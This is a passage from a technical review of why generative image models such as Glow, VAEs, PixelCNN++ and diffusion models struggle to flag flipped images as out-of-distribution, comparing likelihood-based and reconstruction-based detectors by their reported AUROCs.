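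The proposed explanation is convincing either way. A VAE's decoder has to rebuild the image pixel by pixel, so the model must represent where things are in the frame, which a classifier can ignore. If every training image has eyes in the upper half and a chin near the bottom, the model can learn that arrangement, and an upside-down face fits it poorly. CIFAR-10 images have much less of a standard arrangement for a flip to disrupt, because a frog may sit anywhere and an aeroplane may point in any direction.

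Chauhan and colleagues tested part of this by training a separate VAE on each of four CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, ships, frogs and deer). Detection, averaged over other datasets, improved by 6 to 20 points compared with a VAE trained on all ten classes. It was still worse than for faces, cars and signs, and the experiment did not include flips.

The benchmark figures mostly fit this account. Digits, clothes and portraits are centred and upright, and their vertical flips are easier to detect than those of the varied photographs in CIFAR-10. SVHN does not fit, although its house numbers are roughly centred and nearly always upright, and Chauhan and colleagues list it among the datasets with a consistent layout. Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of only 50.2% on its vertical flips in both comparisons.

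The type of model may be part of the explanation. For vertical flips of FashionMNIST, the VAE of Morningstar and colleagues reached 70.2% and the Glow model of Graham and colleagues 55.5%. The VAE compressed each picture into just two numbers, which largely forced it to learn typical shapes in typical places. Glow has no such restriction because its code keeps every pixel value.

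## Experiments on what generative models learn

Glow's likelihood barely separates photographs from their vertical flips, probably because most of that likelihood comes from relations between nearby pixels. Suppose a model's log-likelihood were a sum with one term for each small block of the image,

$$\log m(x)=\sum_i \varphi(b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the block around pixel $i$ and $\varphi$ is the same function everywhere. A vertical flip moves each block to a new position and turns it upside down. If $\varphi$ gives a block and its upside-down copy the same value, the sum can't change, and the AUROC on flips is exactly 50%.

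No real model meets these conditions exactly, and most of the evidence on how close trained models come is indirect. Umapathi and colleagues scored upside-down images, but the other experiments below compared ordinary datasets or altered the models, so any conclusions drawn from them about flipped images are inferences.

### How a coupling layer works

In each coupling layer of Glow and its predecessor RealNVP, a fixed pattern called a mask splits the pixels into two groups. The layer leaves the first group, $x_{\mathrm{id}}$, unchanged and uses a neural network to predict from it a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for every pixel in the second group, $x_{\mathrm{change}}$. It then computes

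$$y_{\mathrm{change}}=\big(x_{\mathrm{change}}+t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)\cdot\exp\big(s(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big).$$

The output still contains the first group, so the layer can recompute $t$ and $s$ from it and undo the step. The next layer swaps the roles of the two groups.

The layer adds the sum of its $s$ values to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies the remainder after the shift, and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalises large values. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood only where $-t$ is close to the pixel's true value. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, concluded that an image gets a high likelihood whenever the coupling layers can predict the hidden pixels accurately.

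For example, suppose a hidden pixel has brightness 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network predicts 0.50, the shift leaves 0.02, and the layer can multiply this by 50 to get 1, an ordinary value for a standard Gaussian. This scaling adds $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats, to the log-likelihood. If the prediction is off by 0.2, multiplying by 50 gives 10, which lowers the Gaussian term by about 50 nats. A factor of 5 would bring the value back to 1, but it adds only 1.6 nats. A prediction ten times as accurate therefore raises the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats for this pixel, assuming later layers don't change the value.

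### Guessing pixels from their neighbours

The usual mask is a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible pixels directly above, below and beside it. Both flows also use a second kind of mask, which splits the image differently but again lets the network predict pixels from their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and plotted its predictions. It predicted the hidden pixels well in clothes and also in MNIST digits, which it was not trained on. The scales were largest in plain areas, where the network only has to predict black for a pixel surrounded by black. The first layers of a RealNVP trained on ImageNet photographs did equally well on CelebA portraits.

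This explains the reversals between datasets. A full-sized RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 10.8% for MNIST digits, and one trained on CelebA had 6.3% for house numbers. It also suggests why flips are hard to detect, since turning a shirt upside down leaves each pixel with the same neighbours and only swaps those above with those below.

To try to keep the network from predicting pixels from their neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues then used a horizontal mask, which hides the whole top or bottom half of the image, so the network has to predict one half from the other. In a flow with three such layers, the first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but the second and third reproduced it almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. The network was trained only on images of clothes, so it could not have learned to predict the top of a digit from its bottom. The first layer had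 evidently encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation.

To make this harder, they designed a cycle mask, which divides the image into quadrants and updates each from the previous one. Information about a quadrant then passes through four layers before it can help to predict the same quadrant. They compared the masks in flows of the same size, with eight coupling layers. They also tried narrowing the networks inside the layers of a standard RealNVP, by forcing the information through a bottleneck of $l$ numbers. They published these results as histograms of log-likelihoods, without AUROCs:

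| Change to the flow | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST higher on average, ranking improved | SVHN higher on average, ranking improved |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher for $l$ = 100, much higher for $l$ = 50 and 10 | SVHN still slightly higher for $l$ = 150, 80 and 30 |

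Restricting local prediction clearly helps, though it does not fully solve the problem on portraits. None of these flows was scored on flipped images. That test would have been useful, because a flow that has to predict the bottom of an image from its top should be more likely to learn to distinguish the two.

Two further experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in the training objective, since the flow has enough capacity. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two datasets cleanly. A flow could presumably learn to reject flipped images in the same way. But the training did not generalize to other data, and the model still gave CelebA portraits about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

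In the other experiment, they encoded various images with a RealNVP trained on portraits, replaced the part of the code for a central 10×10-pixel square with random values, and decoded the result. The flow filled the square with a face, even in house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 photographs. So it had learned something about how faces are put together, but this affected the likelihood too little to stop SVHN images from getting higher likelihoods than the portraits.

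### Low-level features shared by image datasets

If local relations dominate, models trained on different photographs should rank images by likelihood in a similar order. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures. For every pair of models, the rank correlation between their likelihoods for the same images was above 0.96.

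They also built a crude substitute for the likelihood. For each pixel, they took the difference from the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, looked up how common that difference was in a 100-bin histogram, and added up the log-probabilities. The sum had a rank correlation of more than 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Small Glow models trained on 8×8 patches had correlations above 0.95.

The histogram score satisfies both conditions for flip symmetry. Flipping a neighbourhood does not change its mean, so an image and its flip have exactly the same score, provided that the borders are treated alike. A score that cannot detect flips therefore reproduces most of Glow's ranking of ordinary images. This doesn't prove that Glow also fails to detect them, because a correlation measured on upright images does not limit how much the likelihood can change when those images are flipped.

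In another experiment, Schirrmeister and colleagues used the Fourier transform to split images into waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The phases largely determine what the picture shows. The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The hybrids looked much more like the image that supplied the phases, but their likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with those of the other image. Rotating a picture by 180 degrees changes only the phases. A vertical flip changes the phases too, and it also swaps the amplitudes of waves that slant left with those of waves that slant right. A flip therefore preserves most of what drives the likelihood in this experiment.

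The architecture also affects what a model learns. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, which makes local patterns easy to learn. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions in Glow with fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every pixel position. When trained on FashionMNIST, this version modeled the data worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension versus 2.9. But it detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 81%, compared with 15% for the convolutional version.

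Glow processes an image at three scales. At the end of each of the first two, it sets aside half of the remaining values as part of the latent code and passes the rest to a coarser grid. The log-likelihood is the sum of contributions from the three scales, so each contribution can be used as a score by itself. The table gives the AUROCs, in per cent, for a model trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs.

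| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scales | 8.8 | 51.7 | 69.3 |
| First scale (16×16) | 7.0 | 50.7 | 70.3 |
| Second scale (8×8) | 13.5 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Last scale (4×4) | 92.9 | 60.0 | 82.8 |

The contributions of the first two scales vary far more from image to image than those of the last scale, and they dominate the total. They also hardly depend on the training data, whereas the last-scale contributions of models trained on different datasets had an average correlation of only 0.26. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the last-scale codes of a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number, the subjects of the decoded pictures swapped too. A last-scale score might therefore detect flips that the full likelihood misses. But it reached only 60.0% on CIFAR-100, which, like flipped images, has low-level statistics similar to those of CIFAR-10, so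 it may not detect flips well.

Their other method subtracts the log-likelihood of the Tiny Images model from that of the CIFAR-10 model, which cancels the low-level part they share. It reached 93.9% on SVHN, 66.8% on CIFAR-100 and 89.2% on LSUN. Its weakness with flipped images is that most web pictures are the right way up, so the Tiny Images model may also assign higher likelihood to upright images, and the subtraction would remove whatever part of that difference the two models share.

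### Lower layers in hierarchical autoencoders

The same pattern appears in VAEs with several layers of codes. The top code $z_L$ describes the image most abstractly, each code helps to predict the one below it, and the lowest code $z_1$ produces the pixels. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one model on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST and gave both the same images. The two models' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less strongly in later ones.

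The sizes of the codes help explain why the lower ones dominate. In the greyscale model, the lowest code has 14×14×8 = 1,568 numbers, and the two above it have 16 and 8. The KL part of the likelihood bound is summed over all of them, so the 24 numbers in the top two codes have little effect on the total. The FashionMNIST model also rebuilt MNIST digits about as well as clothes. As Havtorn and colleagues discarded more of the lower codes and let the model fill them in from the higher ones, the rebuilt images looked more like clothes.

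They turned this into a score. Write $\mathcal L$ for the usual bound and $\mathcal L^{>k}$ for the bound obtained when the model infers only the codes above level $k$ from the image and generates the rest itself. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathcal L(x)-\mathcal L^{>k}(x),$$

and a large value means that the higher codes alone describe the image badly. With the FashionMNIST model and $k=1$, the cost of an average clothing image rose from 0.420 to 0.476 bits per dimension, and that of a digit from 0.317 to 0.601. The increase is 0.056 for clothes and 0.284 for digits. The AUROC for digits was 26.8% with the usual bound, 59.3% with $\mathcal L^{>1}$ and 96.4% with the difference. A tighter estimate of the bound, using 250 samples per image, raised it to 98.4%.

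A similar model reached 81.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and a ten-layer model called BIVA reached 89.1%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues reported results for the value of $k$ that worked best on each OOD dataset, which a user would not know in advance. They also say that the score assumes a difference in high-level features and would probably fail without one. An upside-down boot seems to meet this condition, since it has familiar edges and textures in an unfamiliar arrangement, but their test datasets include no flipped images.

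### Adding an edge channel

In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, Cai and Li (2022) change the training instead of the score. They blur a greyscale copy of each image and subtract the blurred version from the sharp one, which leaves mainly outlines and fine detail. They then train the model on the original image with this high-frequency picture as an extra channel. At test time, they compute the likelihood of all the channels together and apply the PNG complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues.

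With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average AUROC over nine OOD datasets was higher than with the complexity correction alone, rising from 72.7% to 80.2% with Glow, from 87.7% to 92.6% with PixelCNN++, and from 79.8% to 90.6% with a VAE. Giving the extra channel 1.5 times its normal weight raised the VAE's average to 92.7%.

Cai and Li argue that high frequencies carry the semantic content and that the extra channel makes the model less sensitive to the background. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, in which edges are among the features that transfer from one dataset to another. The averages don't resolve the question, because seven of the nine OOD datasets consist of small greyscale pictures, plain colours or noise, which differ from CIFAR-10 in much simpler ways than subject matter. On LSUN, whose photographs are closer to CIFAR-10, Glow's AUROC was 89.0% with plain likelihood,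 21.3% with the complexity correction and 11.4% with both the correction and the extra channel.

The extra channel adds no new evidence that an image has been flipped. The blur treats up and down alike, so flipping an image just flips its edge picture. The model could be sensitive to orientation only through what it learns about where edges belong, and Cai and Li did not test for this sensitivity.

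### Local cues to orientation

A model can be entirely local and still respond to flips, because $\varphi$ need not treat up and down alike. For example, the weights of a convolutional filter can be asymmetric. A vertical filter with weights (1, 0, −1) subtracts the pixel below from the pixel above. On a column with grey values (200, 180, 60, 40), it gives 140 at both middle pixels, and on the flipped column it gives −140 at both. Later layers can treat these two values differently.

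Photographs contain cues that could help a model distinguish upright images from vertically flipped ones. Daylight usually comes from above, so round objects tend to be lighter on top and have shadows underneath. Gravity makes drops hang and cloth fold downwards. Such cues can fit into a few pixels, so a model can detect them without representing the whole scene.

Glow could have learned something about up and down even though its AUROC on vertical flips of CIFAR-10 is only 50.5%. Suppose a photograph contains 1,000 independent edges, each with a 52% chance of having its lighter side on top. A model that has learned this percentage would give the flipped photograph a log-likelihood 3.2 nats lower on average. Together, these weak cues would give an AUROC of about 96% if each image were compared with its own flip, but plain likelihood would give an AUROC barely above 50%. Edges in real pictures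 depend on one another, so the true figures would be different.

A vertical flip can also change the likelihood slightly for a technical reason, even if all the filters are symmetric. In an image with an even number of rows, the flip moves every pixel hidden by a checkerboard mask to a visible position, so each coupling layer must predict the other half of the pixels.

### Upside-down faces, signs and house numbers

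Umapathi and colleagues compared images directly with their own upside-down copies. They trained PixelCNN++ on CelebA and found that inverted faces had systematically lower likelihoods than upright ones. The same model gave German traffic signs virtually the same likelihood either way up. (The paper does not define inversion precisely. Its remarks about digits with a horizontal axis of symmetry fit a vertical flip, and those about 6 and 9 fit a rotation by 180 degrees.)

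The traffic signs are a useful control. PixelCNN++ predicts pixels in a fixed order, so flipping any image vertically changes which pixels each prediction is based on. If this order or a general bias toward light from above caused the drop for faces, the signs should show some of it too. They do not, which suggests that the drop comes from something the model learned about faces. The control is imperfect because many traffic signs are nearly symmetric.

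Umapathi and colleagues report in their appendix that, for a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN, the distribution of likelihood differences between upright and vertically flipped house numbers peaks around zero, while a 90-degree rotation clearly lowers the likelihood. They attribute this to digits such as 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same upside down. But 4 and 7 do not, and a purely local model would also behave this way, because a quarter turn exchanges horizontal and vertical edges and a flip does not. The paper does not report separate results for each digit, which would help decide between the explanations.

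Umapathi and colleagues removed layers from a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 to find out which ones matter. The innermost layers work on a coarse 4×4 grid and connect distant parts of the image. Removing them hardly changed the likelihood of SVHN images but noticeably lowered that of CIFAR-10 images. Removing layers that handle finer detail lowered both likelihoods much more. The model had therefore learned some long-range structure from its training data, but most of its predictions depended on nearby detail.

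They also tested how strongly three kinds of model depend on local detail by replacing the 3×3 neighbourhood of a pixel with random values and measuring the drop in likelihood. They compared this drop with the improvement from their two corrections, which subtract the likelihoods of rearranged copies of the image. The improvements in the table are average relative gains in AUROC over plain likelihood on photographic datasets.

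| Model | Loss of likelihood from local noise | Gain from stirring | Gain from shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | largest | about 57% | about 47% |
| Glow | intermediate | about 17% | about 38% |
| VAE | smallest | about 21% | about 24% |

Umapathi and colleagues conclude that the corrections help most where a model relies most on local dependencies. The averages of the two corrections fit this conclusion, but they cover only three models, and with stirring alone the VAE gained more than Glow. The VAE also received extra corrections for brightness and contrast, so its gain does not come from the rearranged copies alone.

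The ranking of the models by local dependence is more directly relevant to flips. VAEs rank last, which agrees with the FashionMNIST benchmark results, where a VAE detected vertical flips better than Glow did. PixelCNN++ ranks first, and Umapathi and colleagues found that its likelihoods for handwritten digits and their stirred copies largely overlapped. They suggest that the strokes are simple enough for PixelCNN++ to predict in any orientation. VAEs, however, detect flipped digits with AUROCs of 80% or more.

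## Generative detectors that respond to layout

A generative model can learn where things belong in an image even if its likelihood barely reflects this. Several newer detectors therefore keep the generative model but compute a different score from it. The largest reported improvement on vertical flips comes from a diffusion model that Graham and colleagues tested alongside Glow and autoencoder baselines. It detected upside-down CelebA portraits with an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 57.9% for Glow's likelihood.

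### Rebuilding an image from 100 noise levels

The detector uses an ordinary diffusion model trained only on ID images. To score a test image $x$, it first mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

As the step number $t$ rises from 0 to 1,000, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0. With the linear schedule that the paper describes, the image keeps about 89% of its strength at step 100, 36% at step 400 and 6% at step 700.

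The detector makes noisy copies of the image at 100 evenly spaced steps, and the model removes the noise from each copy in stages. The detector then compares each rebuilt image with the original using two measures. Pixel error is the mean squared difference in pixel values. Perceptual error, LPIPS, is the distance between the two images in the internal features of AlexNet, an image classifier. It matches how different the images look to people more closely than pixel error does.

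These 200 errors have very different scales, since an image rebuilt from heavy noise always differs more from the original. The detector therefore standardizes each error against the same error, at the same noise level, on a validation set of ID images. If the validation images have a mean pixel error of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, an error of 0.013 becomes 1.5. The OOD score is the average of all 200 standardized errors:

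$$o(x)=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{t}\sum_{m}\frac{d_m(x,\hat x_t)-\mu_{m,t}}{s_{m,t}},$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the image rebuilt from step $t$, $d_m$ is the pixel or perceptual error, and $\mu_{m,t}$ and $s_{m,t}$ are the validation mean and standard deviation.

A moderate amount of noise hides the fine detail of a face and leaves blurred patches of light and dark. The model fills in the rest from what it learned about upright portraits, in which the eyes are in the upper half and the mouth is below them. If the portrait is upside down, the model may draw a mouth where the eyes were or turn the chin into a forehead, so the result differs from the input. With very little noise, local detail may be enough to restore the face in either orientation. With almost complete noise, the model generates a new portrait unrelated to the input, so it rebuilds upright faces badly too.

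Graham and colleagues show example reconstructions from a model trained on house numbers. When the model reconstructed an upright house number from steps 500 to 600, the result still resembled the input. Reconstructions of the OOD examples, which included a vertically flipped and a horizontally flipped house number, began to differ visibly from the input after about step 100.

The AUROCs on flips, in per cent, were:

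| Trained on | VFlip | HFlip |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 88.6 | 65.1 |
| CelebA | 93.3 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2 | 50.5 |
| SVHN | 58.2 | 61.6 |

No other detector in that comparison exceeded 54.2% on vertical flips of CIFAR-10. The SVHN results are modest, but horizontal flips were easier to detect than vertical ones, possibly because a 3 looks much the same after a vertical flip but wrong after a horizontal one. The 50.3% on mirrored portraits is little evidence about the method, because every detector in the comparison performed at chance on them.

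### Why flipping should raise the error

Like likelihood, reconstruction error favours simple images. With pixel error alone, the diffusion detector trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 40.2% on SVHN. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, analyse this reversal for an ideal denoiser, which returns the average of all clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. At any noise level, OOD images have a mean squared error that exceeds that of ID images by

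$$\Delta=\big[V_{\mathrm{OOD}}-V_{\mathrm{ID}}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big\lVert D_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x_t)-D_{\mathrm{ID}}(x_t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are the ideal denoisers for the two kinds of data, and $V_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $V_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are the errors each makes on its own data. The bracket is negative when the OOD images are easier to denoise. The last term can't be negative, but it may be too small to offset the bracket. Using trained denoisers, Javid and colleagues estimated that for SVHN images and models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the last term offset only 18% to 51% of the negative bracket.

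The bracketed term is exactly zero for flipped images, because flipped Gaussian noise is just as likely as unflipped noise, which makes flipped photographs as hard to denoise as the originals. A denoiser that is ideal for the originals therefore never reconstructs flipped images better than the originals on average, and it reconstructs them worse wherever its output depends on orientation. This parallels the earlier result that entropy cancels in the likelihood of flipped images.

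The earlier two-pixel dataset, in which the light pixel (1) is above the dark one (0) in 90% of the images, shows the size of the effect. When noise hides the image completely, the ideal denoiser always returns the average image, (0.9, 0.1). Its squared error is 0.02 if the light pixel was on top and 1.62 if it was on the bottom. The mean error is therefore 0.18 on the original dataset and 1.46 on the flipped one.

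Orientation accounts for at most one bit of likelihood, but a model that reconstructs a portrait in the wrong orientation may change most of its pixels. This probably helps to explain why a diffusion model can detect flips that barely affect Glow's likelihood. The result does not guarantee detection, because it concerns the mean error of an ideal one-step denoiser, while the detector rebuilds images in many steps. As with likelihood, the difference must also be large compared with the ordinary variation between images.

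### What the ablations show about flips

Graham and colleagues published results for many reduced versions of the detector. These are the AUROCs, in per cent, for vertical flips:

| Version | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error at step 250 only | 81.0 | 54.2 | 78.1 | 50.2 |
| Pixel error at 100 levels | 83.6 | 57.2 | 86.5 | 58.8 |
| Perceptual error at 100 levels | 81.5 | 58.6 | 87.6 | 53.4 |
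| Both errors at 100 levels | 88.6 | 63.2 | 93.3 | 58.2 |
| Both errors, scored by a one-class SVM | 82.5 | 52.8 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Both errors, steps 10 to 400 | 87.6 | 61.4 | 90.7 | 63.6 |
| Both errors, steps 10 to 200 | 82.8 | 60.5 | 87.4 | 62.7 |

Using many noise levels helps most on portraits and house numbers (SVHN). Adding the perceptual error to the pixel error improves results by another five to seven points on every dataset except SVHN, where it makes almost no difference.

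The one-class SVM uses the same 200 errors but loses most of the signal on CIFAR-10. Graham and colleagues suggest that it overfits when the errors are noisy and overlap heavily. It may also lose signal because it can flag unusually small errors as well as large ones, whereas an average flags only large ones. Flipping should increase the errors, so ignoring the direction of the change discards part of a weak signal, as the typicality test does with likelihood.

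Light noise provides more of the signal than the example of the half-erased face suggests. With only the first 20 noise levels, at which the picture is still clearly visible, the detector reaches an AUROC of 87.4% on flipped CelebA faces. The same restriction reduces the FashionMNIST model's AUROC for MNIST digits from 97.4% to 69.7%. The CelebA model must therefore make mistakes on upside-down faces even when restoring only moderately noisy detail, possibly because it has learned shading and the shapes of features in one orientation.

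The heaviest noise still helps detection on portraits but hurts it on house numbers. At full noise, the rebuilt image is a random new sample from the model. If the model is accurate, flipped images differ from such samples more than originals do, and the extra mean squared error equals the squared distance between the dataset's average image and its flip. The average portrait has a clear top and bottom, but the average house number is probably close to a uniform grey, so the high noise levels would add little except random variation to the score. Leaving them out raises the AUROC on SVHN from 58.2% to 63.6%, but a user would need flipped examples to know this in advance. Graham and colleagues also expect the highest useful noise level to increase with image size.

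The detector's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Rebuilding an image from 100 levels takes 5,050 runs of the network, even with a fast sampler that uses at most 100 steps. With 25 levels it takes 1,225 runs, and the AUROC on vertical flips drops by less than two points on every dataset. With two levels it takes 66 runs, but the AUROC on CelebA falls to 69.7%. Javid and colleagues timed a version with 350 runs at 3.62 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Graham and colleagues consider their method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

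### Fitting a prior after training

Li and colleagues improved flip detection with a change to a VAE that takes much less computation. The usual likelihood bound compares the code of an image with a standard Gaussian prior. Training pulls the codes towards this prior, but they never fill it evenly. Some regions that the prior rates as likely may contain no training codes, and the code of an unfamiliar image can fall there without a penalty.

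For example, suppose the code is a single number and the training codes form two equal clusters around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard Gaussian prior peaks at 0, so it gives a code of 0 a log-density 0.5 nats higher than a code of 1. A prior that matches the two clusters gives a code of 0 a log-density 11.8 nats lower than a code of 1.

The post-hoc prior (PHP) is such a fitted prior. After training the VAE, Li and colleagues freeze it, encode the training images, and fit a second model $\hat q(z)$ to the resulting codes. This model is a small recurrent network that predicts each of the code's 200 numbers from the ones before it. The score replaces only the prior in the likelihood bound:

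$$\mathrm{PHP}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\hat q(z)\big),$$

with higher values for more normal images. On an A100, fitting the second model takes about half an hour, compared with five to seven hours for the VAE, and scoring a colour image takes 11.0 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

These are their AUROCs, in per cent, for vertical flips:

| Trained on | Likelihood | Post-hoc prior | Change |
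|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 69.5 | 86.2 | +16.7 |
| CelebA | 74.2 | 85.7 | +11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5 | 53.7 | +4.2 |
| SVHN | 50.4 | 52.7 | +2.3 |
| MNIST | 82.7 | 84.9 | +2.2 |

The VAE and its reconstruction term are the same in both columns, so the improvement must come from the codes. The encoder evidently maps many upside-down clothes and faces to regions where it rarely maps upright ones. The gain on MNIST may be small because some flipped digits resemble other digits, so their codes could fall inside an existing cluster.

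The two lowest results fit what Li and colleagues found when comparing datasets. They plotted the codes in two dimensions and found that FashionMNIST and MNIST were clearly separate but CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped. The fitted prior raised the AUROC from 23.5% to 89.7% on the first pair but only from 24.9% to 39.6% on the second, where a better prior can't separate images whose codes overlap.

### Can the fitted prior do worse than likelihood?

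Li and colleagues argue that a new detector should always match or beat plain likelihood, a property they call incremental effectiveness. They measure it by the difference between the mean scores of ID and OOD data. For the post-hoc prior, the claim is that

$$\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{OOD}}\|\hat q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{ID}}\|\hat q)\big]-\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{OOD}}\|p)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{ID}}\|p)\big]\ge 0,$$

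where $q_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are the distributions of the codes and $p$ is the standard Gaussian. A good fit does make $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{ID}}\|\hat q)$ small. But the inequality also depends on where the OOD codes fall, which the method does not control.

The two clusters from the example give a counterexample. Suppose every OOD image has a code very close to +1, the centre of a cluster. Under the standard Gaussian, the mean log-density is −1.42 for the OOD codes and −1.44 for the ID codes, so the OOD codes score only 0.02 nats higher. Under the fitted prior, the values are about 0.00 and −0.50, and the gap grows to 0.5 nats. The fitted prior makes the ranking worse because the OOD codes are more typical than most training codes. A set of unusually plain, average-looking images might behave like this. Flipped images seem less likely to, but the derivation doesn't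 rule it out.

A larger difference in means also does not guarantee a higher AUROC, since the new prior may widen the spread of the scores. The AUROC never fell in the comparisons that Li and colleagues report, including those with flipped images, but other measures sometimes got worse. When the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on detecting face photographs from the LFW dataset, the AUROC rose from 64.2% to 64.6%, but the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 80% also rose, from 59.4% to 64.7%.

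The related claim, that the complete detector does at least as well as each of its parts, is false in one case. With a model trained on CelebA, the complete detector reached 95.8% on SVHN, while DEC, the part with the complexity correction, reached 99.7% by itself. The evidence suggests that the complete detector is usually no worse than likelihood, which is still a good result for a method that adds little computation to an existing VAE.

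### Scoring the encoder and decoder separately

The post-hoc prior still adds the reconstruction term and the code term together, so an unusually good reconstruction can hide an unusual code. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* tries to prevent this cancellation with a method called LPath, which keeps three statistics of a VAE apart:

$$u=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert,\qquad v=\lVert \mu_z(x)\rVert,\qquad w=\lVert \sigma_z(x)\rVert .$$

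The first measure is the reconstruction error. The encoder gives each dimension of the code a mean and a standard deviation, and $v$ and $w$ are the lengths of the resulting vectors $\mu_z$ and $\sigma_z$. Length is useful because the codes of training images lie close to a sphere around the origin, so a code far inside or outside that sphere suggests that the image is out of distribution.

LPath then fits a simple outlier detector to the three values from the training images. The main version uses COPOD, which scores how far each value lies in the tails of its training distribution. The design is similar to DoSE, but the choice of statistics comes from a theoretical argument. The three values summarize the parameters of the encoder's and decoder's distributions, which contain everything the VAE uses to compute its likelihood.

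A second version uses two VAEs. One has a code of only one or two numbers, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, and it supplies the reconstruction error. The other has a code of about 1,000 numbers, which should keep different images apart, and it supplies the two lengths. The paper reports AUROCs rounded to whole per cents:

| Trained on | VFlip: likelihood | VFlip: one VAE | VFlip: two VAEs | HFlip: likelihood | HFlip: one VAE | HFlip: two VAEs |
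|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60 | 87 | 78 | 59 | 65 | 77 |
| FashionMNIST | 83 | 81 | 87 | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 61 | 65 | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| SVHN | 50 | 56 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 56 |

Separating the statistics clearly helps on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, the version of LPath with one VAE did slightly worse than likelihood. Neither version is consistently better than the other, so a user without flipped images would not know which to choose.

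The code statistics can also miss a flipped image. If flipping moves the image's code to an unusual position at the usual distance from the origin, $v$ stays the same. The post-hoc prior could penalize that code because it models position as well as distance.

The paper uses a theorem about when detection must succeed to explain why flips are difficult. The theorem applies when ID and OOD images are separated by at least some margin, excluding the least likely images. If this margin is more than twice the largest reconstruction error on ID data, then for most images either the codes are well separated or the VAE reconstructs the OOD image badly. The separation between codes also depends on how smooth the encoder and decoder are. According to the paper, flipped datasets have a small margin, so the theorem guarantees little for them.

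This is convincing for mirrored cars, which could have been in the training set. It is less convincing for vertical flips of photographs, because two datasets can be close in pixel values and still contain enough evidence to separate them. The small margin explains why the guarantee is weak, but a detector can still succeed where no guarantee applies, as the classifier-based detector ODIN did on CIFAR-10, where it reached 84.2%.

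### Richer diffusion features in DISC

DISC, which Jaziri and colleagues designed to tell different kinds of shift apart, also keeps separate measurements, but takes them from a diffusion model. At each noise level, it compares the noisy image with the model's denoised estimate using pixel error, LPIPS and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and texture. It also measures how stable the network's internal features are under small changes. Finally, it computes the KL divergence between the noisy and denoised images' histograms of local texture patterns and of wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at different scales.

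All these values form one vector. For ordinary OOD detection, DISC fits an isolation forest to the vectors of ID images. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that become isolated after few splits.

There is some evidence that the vector contains information about flips. With a model trained on pictures of butterflies, the average SSIM of flipped images differed visibly from that of the originals as denoising progressed, as did the average for images with a black patch. LPIPS was more useful for other shifts. Because these curves are averages, they don't show how much the scores of individual images overlap and can't be converted into an AUROC.

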